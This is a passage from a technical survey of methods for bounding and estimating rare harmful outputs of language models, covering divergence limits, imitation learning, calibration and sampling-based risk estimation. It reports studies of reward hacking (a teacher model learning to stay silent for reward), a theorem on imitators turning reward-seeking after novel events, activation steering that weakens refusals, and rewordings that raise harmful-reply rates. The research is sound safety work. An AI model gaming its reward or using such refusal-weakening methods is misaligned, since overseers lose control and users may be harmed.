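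Suppose people never write anything in A, but the base model does so 1% of the time. The base model's excess loss can still be as low as 0.01 nats. A final model identical to the base model has used none of its budget, but its divergence from the text is infinite. With a budget of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the final model could write a reply in A every time. If the base model's rate were one in a million, a budget of 13.8 nats would be enough for the final model to do this.

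Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator, the weighted mixture of all programs under the Solomonoff prior. For every program in the mixture, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the reward by any means. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights depends only on the extra length. Once the event happens, a reinforcement learner can switch to the reward-seeking behavior for a penalty of roughly as many bits as the extra length.

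More training data makes this harder only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive another network rated the student's replies. They set a fixed limit on the reverse divergence over the whole conversation. The model learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. A limit of 20 nats was enough for it to settle into silence, and with 10 nats it did so less consistently.

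A model limited to a divergence of 10 nats from the base model can still always do something that the base model does in only one conversation out of 22,026. The researchers doubt that even one training conversation in 22,000 had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing, so they think the model's divergence from real conversations was probably above 10 nats. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat version's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat version's in 88.7%.

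Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, and continuing a pattern of silence then added almost none. When the researchers lengthened conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with a limit of 20. They recommend that developers consider the total divergence instead of the average per token.

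The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior that the base model did not readily rule out, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximizing the reward, as it does for the theorem's bad policies. The researchers acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

### Learning from demonstrations

The results so far assume we already know that the model is close to something trustworthy. Researchers in imitation learning study when training can produce such a model. The learner watches an expert and tries to act the same way. The most common method, behavior cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's actions. Training a language model on log loss is behavior cloning with tokens as the actions.

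Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure how well this works by the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole sequences,

D² = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²,

which is between 0 and 2. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of N models and the expert's own distribution is one of them. If it picks the model with the lowest total log loss on n independent demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

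D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n.

This standard result for log loss has a short proof. The average of √(Q(y)/P(y)) over the expert's sequences is 1 − D²/2, so the product of these square roots over n independent demonstrations averages at most e^(−nD²/2). A model Q can have a lower loss than the expert's distribution on the demonstrations only if this product exceeds 1, and the probability of that is at most the product's average. Setting the bound e^(−nD²/2) to δ/N for each of the N models and applying the union bound gives the result.

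The entropy of the text and the length of the sequence, which caused problems in earlier sections, don't appear here. Entropy drops out because the expert's distribution is one of the candidates, so the learner can compare its loss with the others' without knowing which candidate is the expert's. Length drops out because the proof treats each whole sequence as one data point. Foster and colleagues note that N would grow with length if the model had separate parameters for each position, but language models share parameters across positions.

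Sorting replies into harmful and harmless can't increase the distance, so

Q(A) ≤ (√P(A) + D)²,

and Q(A) is at most D² if the source never writes anything in A. To guarantee a rate of at most one in a billion in that case, n has to be about 2 × 10⁹ × ln(N/δ). With two candidate models and δ = 0.01, that is about ten billion replies. If the candidates are all the possible 2-bit copies of LLaMA2-7B, ln N is 9.7 billion and the requirement is 2 × 10¹⁹ replies. At 500 tokens each, this is about eight billion times the size of Amber.

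A better proof might reduce the dependence on N, but not the need for roughly a billion demonstrations. If two candidates differ only on a prompt that comes up once in a billion times, a much smaller set of demonstrations will probably miss it, and the learner will have to guess. Relatedly, Foster and colleagues prove that with only two candidates, even if the learner can consult the expert during training, the expected shortfall can't in general shrink faster than 1/n.

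The next table compares these measures of closeness and the total variation distance that Su and colleagues used, each set to 0.01 for a whole reply.

| Measure of closeness, equal to 0.01 | Largest Q(A) if P(A) = 10⁻⁹ | Largest Q(A) if P(A) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the ratio cap, M | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P) | 0.08% | 0 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.0% | 1.0% |
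| Total variation distance | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Excess log loss, KL(P‖Q) | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A given value of Hellinger distance limits rare harm no better than the same value of excess loss. Its advantage is that the theorem gives us a value for it even when we don't know the entropy. A limit on total variation from the reference model works particularly poorly for reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the reward become more probable, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

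For language models, the least plausible assumption is that the source is among the candidates. Nobody expects any setting of a network's parameters to reproduce the distribution of all web text exactly. The estimate of 37 nats of excess loss per reply for the best public model is also hard to reconcile with a tiny Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues extend their results to families that contain only an approximation of the expert, but leave a thorough study of that case to others. The guarantee also assumes that the demonstrations answer the same mix of prompts that people will use.

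Guarantees in terms of forward divergence again involve smoothing. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyzes a learner that adds one to the count of every possible action, so every action gets a nonzero probability. The learner's divergence from the expert shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. But suppose there are 50,000 possible actions, and the learner has seen the expert a million times in a situation where the expert only ever uses ten of them. The learner gives each of the other 49,990 actions a probability of about one in a million, so it takes an action the expert never would 4.8% of the time.

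### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A learner could also refuse to act on anything it hasn't yet learned. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that can hand a decision back to the demonstrator, the person it is imitating.

The imitator starts with a prior weight for each possible model of the demonstrator and updates the weights as it watches. At every step, it keeps the models that still have substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

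In the recipe example, suppose two models remain. One gives sugar 1/2, salt 1/4, flour 1/4 and lye 0, and the other gives them 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/8. The minimum probabilities are 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 0, which sum to 7/8. The imitator therefore asks for help the remaining one time in eight, and it never adds lye on its own initiative.

As long as the imitator keeps the true model of the demonstrator among its candidates, its probability of taking any action itself is at most the demonstrator's. This is a ratio cap with M = 0, so the probability that the imitator completes a harmful reply without asking for help is at most P(A). The rest of the paper covers how often the imitator asks for help and what happens when it does.

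Let w be the prior weight of the true model, and let β be the threshold for keeping a model, relative to the models with at least as much weight. The true model is never dropped with probability at least 1 − β/w, so this bound limits the chance of dropping it to one in a billion only if β is at most a billionth of w. But a lower threshold keeps more models, which then disagree more often, and the proven limit on requests for help grows as 1/β³.

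The researchers tried this on a small simulated problem, in which the demonstrator recommends restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. The imitator considered 531,441 models, with β set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run across 20 runs. No client quit over bad recommendations.

The proven limits are far looser than this result. For the same problem, the theorem only limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, if all models start with equal weight. Another theorem covers replies or events in which the demonstrator had a part. It shows that their probability under the imitator goes to zero as their probability under the demonstrator does. With the travel agency's numbers, its limit on the imitator's probability is below 1 only for events whose probability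 under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−3 × 10¹⁹), so it gives no usable number for a one-in-a-billion event.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe their main assumptions as weaknesses. One of the imitator's models must match the demonstrator exactly, which they consider unrealistic in many contexts. Someone must also choose β without knowing w, and the paper gives no general method for doing so. The theorems about events also assume that the world responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

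Cohen and colleagues (2024) recommend using this imitator as the reference for reinforcement learning. Since its probabilities are never above the demonstrator's, a limit on reverse divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. The trained policy therefore can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. However, if the demonstrator does something once in a billion times, a limit of 1 nat still allows the policy to do it with a probability of up to 5.9%.

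Nobody has a practical version for large models. An exact version would have to track the weights of every possible model, and the paper leaves open how to approximate this. It suggests that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but expresses reluctance to endorse using one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Calibration on sets that an adjustment can pick out

Calibration requires much less of a model than matching the source. Take a set A and multiply the model's probability for every reply in it by e^λ, then rescale so that all probabilities add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the expected loss becomes

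ln(1 − Q(A) + Q(A)e^λ) − λP(A).

The slope of the loss at λ = 0 is Q(A) − P(A). If no choice of λ lowers the loss, this slope must be zero, so Q(A) = P(A). The model can still assign the wrong probabilities to other events.

The conclusion holds only for sets that some available adjustment can identify. An adjustment can identify replies that contain the word "lye", but it can't identify replies that give someone the wrong birthday unless it has access to the right birthdays. Two papers use this difference to prove that a well-trained base model will make false statements.

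In Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, each document states at most one fact, everything in the training data is true, and no rule connects the facts. Who ate what for lunch last Tuesday is an example. If many facts appear exactly once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. The share of documents whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of how often a new document will state an unseen fact. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about that much probability, but it can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones. With probability at least 99%, they get

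rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the others. There is no such argument for facts that appear many times or follow from a rule, like arithmetic.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that a fact in this framework is any statement that the source can produce, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" if it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. In the notation used here, hallucinations are a set A with P(A) = 0, and the theorem gives a lower limit on Q(A). If 20% of the model's documents fall in that set, its excess loss must be at least 0.22 nats per document, by the inequality from the section on the upper limit. A calibrated model can therefore put a fifth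 of its probability on text that the source never produces.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a more general result by using the model as a classifier. They mix valid statements from the source with an equal share of random errors. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any model,

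error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between Q and P on the set of statements above the threshold.

The proof adds up two kinds of mistake. The first is errors above the threshold, which each have probability more than 1/|E| and so add directly to the error rate. The second is valid statements below the threshold. If the source gives these some probability, calibration forces the model to give nearly as much to the text below the threshold. Valid statements there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, so the rest goes to errors.

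The theorem needs calibration only on that single set. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 because that answer is rare in the source. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, because it is the slope of the loss as we rescale the probabilities above the threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has 364 wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

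These theorems show that a good predictor of text must sometimes do something undesirable. Training after pretraining can reduce these errors, but the model then predicts text less well. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy much better before reinforcement learning than after. Most models people use have had such training, so we can't assume they are calibrated.

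### Why training leaves rare errors alone

Calibration could still give a useful guarantee if training reliably corrected Q(A) for every recognizable harmful set A. How strongly training pushes toward this correction depends on how much the correction would lower the loss. Since it changes only the total probability of A, the best choice of λ lowers the loss by exactly d(P(A)‖Q(A)), the first term of the excess-loss identity.

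The table lists this gain for some examples. The last column gives the number of training replies to prompts of the relevant kind needed for the total reduction in loss to match the number of bits it takes to write the correction into the model. That number is assumed to be a thousand bits, or 693 nats, as for the rule about lye.

| Source, P(A) | Model, Q(A) | Gain (nats per reply) | Replies needed to repay 1,000 bits |
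|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.037 | 19,000 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.010 | 69,000 |
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 700 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion |

In the last row, the model is harmful ten times as often as the source, and correcting this would lower the loss by about 10⁻¹¹ nats per token. Chang and colleagues found a typical difference of 0.014 nats per token between two runs of the same recipe, which is about a billion times larger. If only a small share of prompts are relevant, the average reduction in loss is even smaller.

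The theorems about false statements avoid this problem because they need calibration only on a set that makes up a large part of the text. A model that gave such a set 60% probability when the source gives it 50% could lower its loss by 0.02 nats per document by matching the source. Training on millions of documents would almost certainly correct this error.

Calibration measurements are also too coarse for rare events. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a simple correction could reduce the best model's log loss by at most 0.34%, which is about 2.6 nats over a 500-token reply. A separate error a hundredth that size could let a model write something harmful in 2.5% of its replies when the source never does.

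## Bounding the harmful behavior directly

The theorem that bounds log loss through compression works for any loss with a limited range, so we can apply it directly to harmful behavior. If the loss is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the probability of a harmful reply. The bound no longer involves the entropy of text or the length of replies, and the model needs no smoothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

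### The compression bound applied to harm

A trial consists of a prompt from some source and the random numbers that determine which reply a model samples, so we can run the same trial on any model. Someone then labels the reply as harmful or harmless.

Suppose that a model h writes harmful replies at a rate q. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). If q is larger than (ln 1/w(h) + ln 1/δ)/n, where w(h) is the model's prior weight, that chance is below δ·w(h). The weights add up to at most 1, so by the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

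q ≤ (L ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / n

for every model that passes all n trials, where L is the model's description length in bits.

This formula has no square root, unlike the one from Hoeffding's inequality, because that inequality underestimates how strongly a perfect record supports a low rate. But L is still 9.7 billion nats (14 billion bits) for the 2-bit copy of LLaMA2-7B, so certifying a rate of at most one in a million takes about 10¹⁶ labeled trials. A service that writes a billion replies a day would need about 27,000 years to produce that many.

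### The 3/n rule

If a tester fixes the model before drawing the trials, the bound has to cover only that model, which can have all of the prior weight. The description length then disappears, and the limit becomes ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n (the 3/n rule). Certifying a failure rate of one in a million now takes 3 million trials, about three billion times fewer than before.

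The difference comes from whether the trials could have influenced the model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 3 million dangerous prompts until it refuses all of them. A network with 7 billion parameters might do this by memorizing those prompts, while still complying with every other dangerous request. Its perfect record on the training prompts would then be no evidence that it refuses others. The compression bound is vacuous here, since 9.7 billion nats divided by 3 million is far above 1. If the developer instead tested the same model on 3 million new prompts, it would comply with one almost immediately.

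There are also cases in between, where the trials influenced only part of the model. The table uses description lengths from the section on compression:

| What the trials could influence | Nats needed to describe it | Trials needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 million |
| The choice among 576 training settings | 6.4 | 9.4 million |
| A fine-tuning change that fits into 22 kilobytes | 120,000 | 120 billion |
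| All of the 2-bit parameters | 9.7 billion | 10¹⁶ |

Testing a few hundred candidates on the same held-out prompts and choosing one therefore loosens the bound only a little. Training on those prompts loosens it a lot, even if the change to the model is small. New prompts are usually much easier to get than 120 billion labels, so a developer has little reason to use the compression version to bound harmful behavior.

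A held-out test also covers the model people use instead of a rounded copy.

The limit applies to a single prompt if every trial is a new reply to that prompt, and to the average over prompts if every trial has a new prompt. In the second case, the model may still fail every time on a rare kind of prompt, as it may under a bound on average log loss.

The 3/n rule requires about 10¹² trials to bound the rate at one harmful reply a year for a service that sends a billion replies a day. That is nearly three years of the service's replies, and every one would have to be labeled and found harmless.

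### Clopper-Pearson intervals

When some trials fail, testers can use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to harmful replies. Suppose that x of n replies are harmful. The upper limit is the rate at which a result of x or fewer would have a probability of only α/2:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = α/2, summed over k from 0 to x,

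where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n replies. The lower limit is the rate at which x or more would have that probability. The interval between them contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the true rate is. For 10,000 replies and α = 0.05, the limits are:

| Harmful replies | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.056% |
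| 4 | 0.011% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.048% | 0.18% |

If none of the n replies is harmful, the upper limit is 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the method uses half of the 5% error probability for the case where the lower limit is too high.

Nazeri and colleagues point out that the lower limit is zero until a harmful reply turns up, which may take an impractical number of samples, and that the limits jump whenever one does. In their example, one model wrote no harmful replies to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1.0 the model uses its own probabilities, and lower values favor the most likely tokens. The guarantee assumes that the tester chose n in advance, but the jumps make it tempting to stop sampling when the interval looks good.

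Plain sampling can prove strong bounds on harmful behavior when harm is common. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies the risk of catastrophic replies over distributions of multi-turn conversations. Under one of these distributions, the certified lower bound for DeepSeek-R1 was over 70% on cybercrime scenarios, according to a University of Washington page on the results by NWQuantum. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were safer than the other models.

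Finding harm in well-behaved models takes many more samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five chat models 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, none of which used a jailbreak. They compared a single reply, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 replies sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

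| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A small language model judged the replies, and with this many attempts, even rare false alarms add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the tested model never wrote one. The judge's false-alarm rate must be lower than that on Olmo's replies, since only 17.9% of requests had any flagged reply. But for the other models, false alarms could account for some of the increase. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

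### Importance sampling

To estimate a rate far below 1/n from n samples, we can sample from a different model that writes harmful replies more often, then correct for the difference. If R is the second model's distribution, then

Q(A) = average over replies y from R of (Q(y)/R(y) if y is in A, and 0 otherwise).

Suppose a model puts lye in a cake recipe once in 10,000 times, and an unsafe version does so half the time. About 500 of 1,000 recipes from the unsafe version will contain lye. If each of these is 5,000 times more likely under the unsafe version than under the original, it counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful recipe. The 500 recipes add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000, with a typical error of about 3%. A sample of 1,000 recipes from the original model would usually contain no lye.

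Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an early version of the problem at the Alignment Research Center. They tried to estimate how often a random input makes a model output a particular token, when the model always outputs its most likely next token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, with each input token drawn independently.

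To get ground-truth token probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. For each model and input distribution, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate them. Two methods used importance sampling, favoring inputs that raise the target token's score.

Importance sampling can fail if it never finds an input that triggers the token, so Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations. One extrapolation method splits the activations from each ordinary input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this makes 4.3 billion combinations, but the method assumes that the two parts are independent. In their tests, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. They remain interested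 in extrapolation because it might work where searching for a harmful input fails.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a given prompt. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering, which means changing its activations while it runs. For harmful requests, they find the direction in which activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ and partly remove it, which weakens the model's tendency to refuse.

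If the unsafe version of the model differs too much from the original, the estimates are poor because a few replies get most of the weight. To limit the difference, the method mixes the unsafe version's next-token probabilities with the original's and switches back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. It sets the steering strength, the mixing proportion and the switching point by searching on a tenth of the requests.

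With 1,000 samples per request, most of the method's estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The method reportedly needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 are reportedly enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Five hundred plain samples would miss a harmful reply that rare about 95% of the time.

However, the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain samples contained a harmful reply, so it doesn't test the much smaller probabilities that the method also reports, such as 5 × 10⁻¹². Those estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. If the original model has a second way of being harmful that the unsafe version rarely uses, a sample from the unsafe version will usually miss it. The formula is still correct on average, but only because a sample would, on rare occasions, include a reply with a very large weight.

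For the same reason, importance sampling doesn't give a proven upper limit on harm. To rule out a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version doesn't favor, a tester needs about as many samples as the 3/n rule requires.

### Approaching rare events in steps

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Suppose we can score how close an input comes to triggering a failure. We start with 1,000 random inputs and keep the half with the highest scores. We then copy the survivors and change the copies at random, rejecting any change that drops a copy below the cutoff. This gives 1,000 new inputs, and we again keep the best half. If the process reaches an actual failure after 30 rounds, the estimated probability is about 2⁻³⁰, or 10⁻⁹. In general,

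P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level).

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem, using the same small models and distributions. The score is the margin by which the target token beats every other token, and the rare event is a positive margin. Text is hard to change in small steps, so they make random changes to the last-layer activations instead, in a way that tends to keep the activations typical of ordinary inputs.

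Parulekar and Liu also criticize how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The original score is infinite if a method estimates a probability of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero. On the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero.

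The best method depended on how heavily the score penalized each kind of error. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the activation-combining method on the two-layer model. The activation-combining method tends to overestimate, so it did better when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily. A safety tester might prefer a method that errs in this direction, but overestimating on average doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

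Parulekar and Liu report that the spread of the estimators' errors across tokens is 0.6 to 3.1, apparently in powers of ten, or factors of about 4 to over 1,000. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Some of the activations that splitting finds may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu say their method estimates risk but doesn't certify safety.

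In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also approach the rare event gradually, but they work with whole completions. They choose a measurable property φ of a completion y, then sample from a tilted distribution proportional to e^(−λφ(y))·Q(y). The further λ is from zero, in either direction, the more the distribution favors extreme values of φ.

They sample by repeatedly editing one completion. For each edit, they cut the text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result depending on how φ has changed. They increase the tilt in ten stages in each direction and combine the samples from all stages, weighting them to represent the original model's distribution.

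The model, TinyStories-8M, writes simple children's stories. The main experiment used a single opening about a rhinoceros and completions of 100 tokens. It considered two properties of the text, reading level and log-probability. For reading level, the unwanted behavior is a completion that is very hard to read. For a fair comparison, plain sampling and editing each used about 400 million tokens, which gave 4.1 million completions by sampling and about 8 million by editing.

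The tilted samples covered completions several orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could reach, with much narrower error ranges. Doubling the number of edits still changed some estimates for the rarest completions by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are likely of the right order of magnitude.

They also found completions that repeat "ru" dozens of times. The model assigns these quite high probability although no human would write them, so they are a small real example of text that log loss never scores.

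The method suits reading level because it changes gradually, so an edit can move a text a little closer to the extreme. A yes-or-no label for harm doesn't show which small edits bring a text closer to being harmful. Dorman and colleagues say that applying the method to yes-or-no properties would require a smoothly varying substitute, such as a reward model's score. They haven't tested the method on harmful replies.

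### From tested prompts to untested ones

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, none designed to get around safety training. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst rewording it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the worst of 25 estimates favors ones that are too high by chance, but plain sampling on the worst rewordings confirmed the high rates.

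To predict the worst case over many prompts, we need the distribution of these probabilities. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts for which the model's probability of a harmful reply is at most τ. If users send n independent prompts from the same source, the chance that at least one of them has a probability above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

When n is much larger than the number of tested prompts, the answer may depend on values of τ that no tested prompt exceeds. According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, the highest values of many distributions follow one of a few standard curves, so we can extend F beyond the data by fitting such a curve to the highest tested values.

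Suppose that the probability of the harmful behavior is above 10⁻⁶ on 10% of 1,000 tested prompts, above 10⁻⁵ on 1% and above 10⁻⁴ on 0.1%. If this trend continues, the probability is above 10⁻² on one prompt in 100,000. A million user prompts would then include about ten of these, although the test contained none.

Jones and colleagues used this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). According to Dorman and colleagues, the paper extrapolated from a small set of test prompts to a much larger set of deployment prompts for Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Angell and colleagues report that estimating the probability of a harmful reply to each prompt by sampling would have taken too much compute. Jones and colleagues therefore used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead. That probability can be far below the total for all harmful replies, because a harmful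 reply can be worded in many ways.

Angell and colleagues used their own estimates instead. They split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to estimate F, and predicted the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close for different thresholds τ. This is a fairly easy test, because the second group is only about 2.3 times as large as the first. If they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. The test therefore provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

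All such forecasts assume that rare failures lie on the same curve as common ones, which is false for a backdoor that responds only to a trigger phrase.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many replies a model will write to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They use survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, which can handle prompts for which no unsafe reply appeared before sampling stopped. They set a lower limit on this number using conformal prediction, whose guarantees normally hold for a chosen share of new prompts from the same source, so the limit can be wrong for any particular prompt.

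### Proving a lower limit by searching the replies

Nazeri and colleagues prove a deterministic lower bound on harm for a single prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, and they assume that if the beginning of a reply is harmful, every continuation of it is too.

If a search finds a harmful beginning with probability 10⁻⁷, the total probability of a harmful reply is at least 10⁻⁷. The probabilities of other harmful beginnings can be added to this, as long as none of them is a continuation of another. The sum is therefore a valid lower bound whenever the search stops. It doesn't depend on sampling, so it has no failure probability δ.

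The limit is useful only if the search finds harmful replies quickly, because the tree is far too large to explore fully. Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies and find the direction in which the model's activations differ between them. At each step, they choose the partial reply that best combines a high probability with activations close to the harmful direction, and extend it with each of its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. They use half of the computing budget for this search and the other half to extend the most promising partial replies by repeatedly adding the most likely next token. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful replies, but the limit is still valid.

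They tested four prompts with a budget of 1,000 tokens each. The table shows the highest lower limit they proved for each prompt, with the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the same settings and budget:

| Model and request | Lower limit from the search | Upper limit from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for authorized use | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
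| Llama-3.2-3B, software for hacking Wi-Fi | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ways to rob a bank | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% |

Plain sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower limits were all zero. A harmful reply with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷ would appear about once in 1.7 million replies on average. The upper limits are so high because a budget of 1,000 tokens covers very few replies. Working backwards from those limits with the Clopper-Pearson formula gives between 11 and 73 replies for the four rows.

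In one experiment, the search found that the model lists the ingredients when its reply opens with "IAA", a token that plain sampling would almost never produce. As with the shallow safety training described earlier, the first token determines the reply here.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful replies they found that "the model cannot be certified for safety". That conclusion holds only if safety means that harm is impossible. The limit for Phi-4 is about a hundred times below the target of one harmful reply a year, so it is compatible with a very strict standard. The limits for Llama-3.2-3B are more informative, because they imply that we should expect at least one harmful reply if a million people sent the request about robbing a bank.

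The limits also depend on the sampling settings. For Phi-4, when the search adds the ten most likely tokens at each step, the limit falls from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at a temperature of 1.0 to 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at 0.4. The proof covers only outputs that would be labeled harmful. In three of the four experiments, an output was labeled harmful if it contained one of three listed words or phrases, so a refusal that mentions one would count as harmful.

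The next table compares the methods. Its last column gives roughly the lowest probability at which the researchers could check their results against plain sampling.

| Method | Result | Covers | Checked down to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | Proven upper and lower limits, at a chosen confidence | One prompt or a distribution | No check needed |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling and extrapolation | Estimate | A distribution of random inputs | 10⁻⁹ |
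| Parulekar and Liu, splitting | Estimate | A distribution of random inputs | 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues, importance sampling | Estimate | One prompt | 10⁻⁴ |
| Dorman and colleagues, tilted sampling | Estimate with error ranges | One prompt | 10⁻⁷ |
| Jones and colleagues, extreme values | Forecast | A distribution of prompts | Not comparable |
| Nazeri and colleagues, tree search | Proven lower limit | One prompt | No check needed |

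Only Clopper-Pearson gives a proven upper limit, which a safety guarantee requires. A tree search could also give one by adding up the probabilities of the harmless replies it finds. If complete harmless replies account for 99% of the probability, harmful replies can account for at most 1%. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for computing proven, non-random limits on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt satisfies a safety property.

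How well this can work depends on how varied the replies are. At the 0.203 nats per token that Kaya measured on Llama-3.2-3B's own replies, a typical 100-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, so a search would have to find hundreds of millions of replies to cover most of the total probability. Sampling and labeling 3 million replies would take much less work and would prove a limit of one in a million. The search is more likely to work for short standard refusals. In the experiment with the bomb request, the budget of 1,000 tokens covered about 73 replies of about 14 tokens each. At the same loss per token, a typical refusal of that length has a probability of about 6%, and a few dozen replies might cover most of what the model writes.
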